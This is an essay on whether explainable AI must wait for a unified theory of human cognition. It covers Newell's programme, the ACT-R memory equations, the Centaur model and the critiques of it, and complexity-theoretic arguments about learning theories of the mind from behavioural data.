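The theories that have helped designers fit explanations to a listener each cover a small part of human thinking. Researchers have worked towards a comprehensive theory for more than fifty years without producing one that most of them accept, so waiting for one could delay explainable AI for a long time.

### Newell and Simon

In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, complained that psychologists studied one effect at a time and built a separate model for each, so their results did not combine into a general theory. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* he called for a single set of mechanisms that would explain problem solving, memory, learning, perception, language, emotion and even dreaming.

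Newell argued that the mind works as one system and that experimental data fit too many different models. A psychologist who studies only how loan officers remember past borrowers, for instance, may find several models of memory that fit equally well. If each model must also explain how the officers learn from defaults and word their letters, most will probably fail. This is the best argument for developing a comprehensive theory before explainable AI. A machine that explains its reasoning has to remember it, select from it and put it into words, and separate theories of those abilities might not fit together.

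Simon preferred to write programs that each simulated how people do one kind of task, and to look for generalisations across them later. Engineers who follow this approach can use the theory of each task as soon as it works.

### How ACT-R adds 5 and 2

Newell's own attempt at a unified theory was the cognitive architecture Soar. A cognitive architecture specifies what stays the same across tasks: the kinds of memory a mind has, how it chooses its next step, how long the steps take and how it learns. Soar's best-known rival, ACT-R, grew out of the psychologist John Anderson's research on memory.

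In ACT-R, separate modules handle vision, memory, the current goal and movement. Rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that" connect them. Only one rule can act at a time, and each takes about 0.05 seconds.

Suppose a simulated child sees "5 + 2". The vision module supplies the numbers, and a rule asks memory for a fact that matches them. Whether the child remembers it depends on the fact's activation, the quantity that CoXAM borrowed from ACT-R. Activation also determines how quickly the fact comes to mind:

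retrieval time = F × e^(−activation)

F is a constant that researchers fit to data. In an example with no noise, F is 0.3 seconds and memory fails if activation is below −1.5. A child who has met "5 + 2 = 7" only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of about −2.3 and cannot remember it. Another rule then counts up from 5, fetching 6 and then 7, and the program stores the result as a new fact. If the child has met the fact twice, 100 and 25 seconds ago, activation is about −1.2 and recall takes 1 second. A third encounter 4 seconds ago would raise activation to about −0.2 and cut the time to about 0.4 seconds.

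ACT-R can therefore account for children who count at first, later remember the answer, and get faster with practice. The program could also explain itself in terms anyone could follow. For example, "I couldn't remember the answer, so I counted up from 5" would accurately describe what it did.

If Soar, in its classic form, has no rule that gives the sum, it sets a goal of finding the answer, counts, and saves the result as a new rule. ACT-R stores the result as a fact instead, so the two leading architectures have given different accounts of how a child learns a simple sum.

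Both architectures rule out some behaviour. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that no serious theory of this kind allows memories of events to become easier to recall over time, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. But an architecture doesn't contain the knowledge a task requires. Somebody usually has to write the rules for counting, and a model of a loan officer would need rules about lending, just as NEOMYCIN needed facts about meningitis. The architectures also cover memory and skill much better than emotion, imagination or how a child's mind develops.

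### A language model trained on psychology experiments

A newer approach is to train a network to predict what people will do in any experiment, and to look for the theory afterwards. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this with a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of its 70 billion. They then trained these new parameters on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten as text. It contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, mostly in learning or decision-making tasks.

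The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they gave Centaur everything the participant had done so far, and it assigned a probability to each possible next response. The average score, −ln(probability of the actual response), was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for existing cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of task, and 0.58 for the original Llama. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the response people actually made. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments the researchers compared.

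Centaur also handled some experiments it had not been trained on. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that search for treasure, and Centaur predicted people's choices well in a version about magic carpets. Its predictions were also good when a third option was added to a two-option task. It predicted people's answers to logic puzzles better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of its training.

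Centaur does not imitate all decision-makers equally well. In one study of economic games, it correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time and an artificial player's moves 35% of the time.

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards the theory that Newell wanted, and write that the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of human cognition.

### Where Centaur stops resembling people

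In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of a human mind. According to Kritik Bakis' news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. An architecture like ACT-R could not respond that fast, because a single rule takes 50 milliseconds.

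Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and replaced the instructions with one to answer "J" every time. Centaur mostly did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. On two of the tasks, it outperformed them even when it was given only the sequence of past choices, without a task description. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

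The false instruction is a slightly unfair test, because the record that followed it showed participants giving other answers, and relying on that record was a reasonable way to predict what they would do. Centaur also did significantly worse without the true instructions, so it used them to some extent. But its success without the task description is hard to reconcile with the idea that it models how people think about the task.

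A more serious problem appears when Centaur has to act by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a game with two options, one of which is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. People notice after several rounds and switch. Because people switch so rarely, a program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about nearly every round, but it will never switch when it plays the game itself. Centaur predicted people's choices well, but when it played, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the worse option to the end.

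The two groups disagree about another game. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more rounds left. On a card-sorting test that Centaur was not trained on, a simpler model built for the test predicted people's behavior better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

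Orr and colleagues, who study cognitive architectures, add that Binz and colleagues didn't compare Centaur with any models built in ACT-R or Soar. Their main complaint is that Binz and colleagues propose no mechanism with Centaur. If it had predicted badly, nobody would know whether the fault lay in the training data, the method or some of its 70 billion parameters, so the failure wouldn't have refuted any idea about the mind. They think the same kind of network could have learned almost any regular behaviour, human or not. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player's behaviour doesn't rule this out, because Binz and colleagues had trained it only on human behaviour.

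Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments may not depend on its size. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants in those experiments, if it has enough trainable additions. The paper concludes that a larger model helps only with unfamiliar experiments, and that neither small nor large models are theories in the sense that ACT-R and Soar are.

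### Predicting a choice and explaining it

An article from Radboud University criticises the idea that AI models explain the mind by comparing them to tide tables, which sailors used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. But a model can both predict and explain. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the electrical signal in a nerve, which have four variables. The equations predict the signal's shape and explain that it arises because sodium rushes into the cell and potassium leaves more slowly.

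Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements that people often confuse: predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. Suppose a language model correctly predicts that a borrower will choose a fixed interest rate over a variable one that is cheaper on average, and adds that she is afraid of losses. She might equally have chosen the fixed rate because it was at the top of the page. Two separate programs, one that predicted choices and one that made up reasons for them, would look just as good. Norvig imagined machines explaining themselves in this way.

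To support the claim about losses, Wang would want a test for which the two accounts predict different results. Researchers could present the same rates in a different order, or describe them as savings instead of extra costs, and see which change affects her choice. In Wang's view, language models have been shown to predict decisions and suggest hypotheses about them, but not yet to explain them.

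Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make a similar case. They want researchers to state in advance which output of a model corresponds to which human measure, for example that people should take longer to read words to which the model assigns a low probability. Researchers should then compare the model with people in the conditions that tell rival theories apart, since a good average can hide failures in those conditions. Finally, they should compare models with different designs or training, or with parts removed, to find out which features the human-like behaviour depends on. A model that passes could be part of an explanation, because researchers would know which of its features produced that behaviour.

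### Rakover's warning

In *How Can Behavior Be Understood if Its Explanation is Not Comprehended?*, the psychologist Rakover (2022) thinks that opaque models may be bringing cognitive psychology to the limit of what it can explain. The field developed by comparing the mind to a computer, which is useful only if people understand the computer. According to Rakover, the programs that now predict behaviour best are networks that even their makers do not understand. If these are also the best models the field can produce, psychologists will be able to predict behaviour without understanding it. Rakover is warning about the present and accepts that better models may come.

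Researchers might try to explain the opaque model with a second program. If that program is also opaque, they will need a third to explain it, and so on. Rakover points out that if people can understand the second program and it predicts everything the model did, they no longer need the model.

He also doubts Taylor and Taylor's plan to study networks with psychologists' experiments, because he thinks the same scientific method produced the opaque models. This objection is weak, because the experiments on Nvidia's steering system showed what made the car turn, regardless of how its designers had built it.

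Binz and colleagues' paper contains a small example of an understandable program replacing an opaque one. In an earlier experiment, participants had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, approved of each. Given the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model. It fit worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

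The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the simple model had missed. In each, people had chosen a product that had fewer approvals but that a more reliable expert had liked. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of approvals and the reliability of the experts behind them. The new model, which can be described in one sentence, scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

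Psychologists no longer need Centaur for this one experiment, although they needed it to find out where the first model went wrong. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) predicts that researchers will work in the same order on a larger scale, first building models that solve realistic problems and then finding simpler accounts of how those models do it. Choosing between two rated products is far from a realistic problem, and nobody knows how much of human thinking can be reduced to a model this short.

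### What the intractability theorem proves

There may also be a mathematical obstacle to learning how people think from records of what they do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, consider an engineer who can collect examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations more often than chance:

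chance of an acceptable response ≥ (acceptable responses ÷ possible responses) + ε

The standard is low. If one response in four is acceptable, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin ε. The engineer's method is also allowed to fail on many attempts.

The theorem is that even this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof shows that anyone with such a method could also quickly distinguish data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than a coin toss. Earlier work had shown that this second problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The theorem depends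 on that belief being correct, and Neerlandistiek (2024) reports that it holds only "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that building AI with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof covers arbitrary patterns of behaviour, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The mathematics would be the same if the proof were about recognising objects in photographs instead of behaving like a person, yet neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs years ago. They could do so because their design suits the structure of pictures.

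Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every conceivable pattern, but engineers only need one that works for the patterns that exist. An AI system can also be highly capable without behaving like a person, so even a proof about real human behaviour would not rule out building one. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and notes that any proof about human behaviour would first need a precise mathematical definition of it.

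*How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, bears more directly on theories of the mind. It considers a scientist who has error-free data and wants a description of the mind short enough to publish. The researchers prove that no fast general procedure will find such a description, even if the mind works by fast computations. With 100 observations, a procedure whose number of steps doubles with each observation would need about 10³⁰ steps, more than the number of seconds since the universe began. But if someone proposes an explanation, the scientist can quickly check whether it fits the data.

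This theorem is also about the general case, and a scientist who makes good assumptions about the mind may have an easier problem. But it suggests that a larger version of Psych-101 would not by itself produce a theory. People would still have to make good guesses and test them, as Binz and colleagues did with the expert ratings.

A short theory is easier to guess than a long one. If a theory can be written as 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million candidates, and a computer could try them all. With 200 choices, there are about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to try. This is a practical argument for Simon's small theories, where they exist.

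### If the theory turns out to be another network

Even if a successor to Centaur one day predicted everything on Newell's list, from problem solving to dreaming, this comprehensive theory would not by itself make AI explainable. A bank looking in it for words to describe its credit model's reasoning would find only the weights of another network. Researchers would have to explain that network first, and if explaining a network requires a theory of human thinking, they would need another such theory to do it.

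Defenders of this view can answer that they always meant a theory people can understand. ACT-R and Soar are theories of this kind, but they are far from complete, and a complete theory might not be simple enough to understand. Since a theory that is both complete and understandable might never arrive, defenders would have to accept that machines may never properly explain themselves, or settle for a theory that covers less of human thinking.

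A narrower theory can still provide a vocabulary for explanations. The model of the product choices, for instance, provides phrases such as "most of the experts approved" and "the most reliable expert disagreed". A bank whose network combined reports from several credit agencies might be able to use similar phrases in a refusal letter, but it would first have to test whether the network weighed the reports that way.

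Those who think explainable AI needs no theory of human thinking can hold that view even if a comprehensive theory never arrives. They might even have a use for an opaque model of people. Orr and colleagues criticize Centaur but recommend developing it as a practical tool for prediction. A bank could test draft letters on a simulated applicant and discard those that misled it, without knowing why they did. The bank should still test the remaining letters on real applicants, given how Centaur behaved when it played the games itself.
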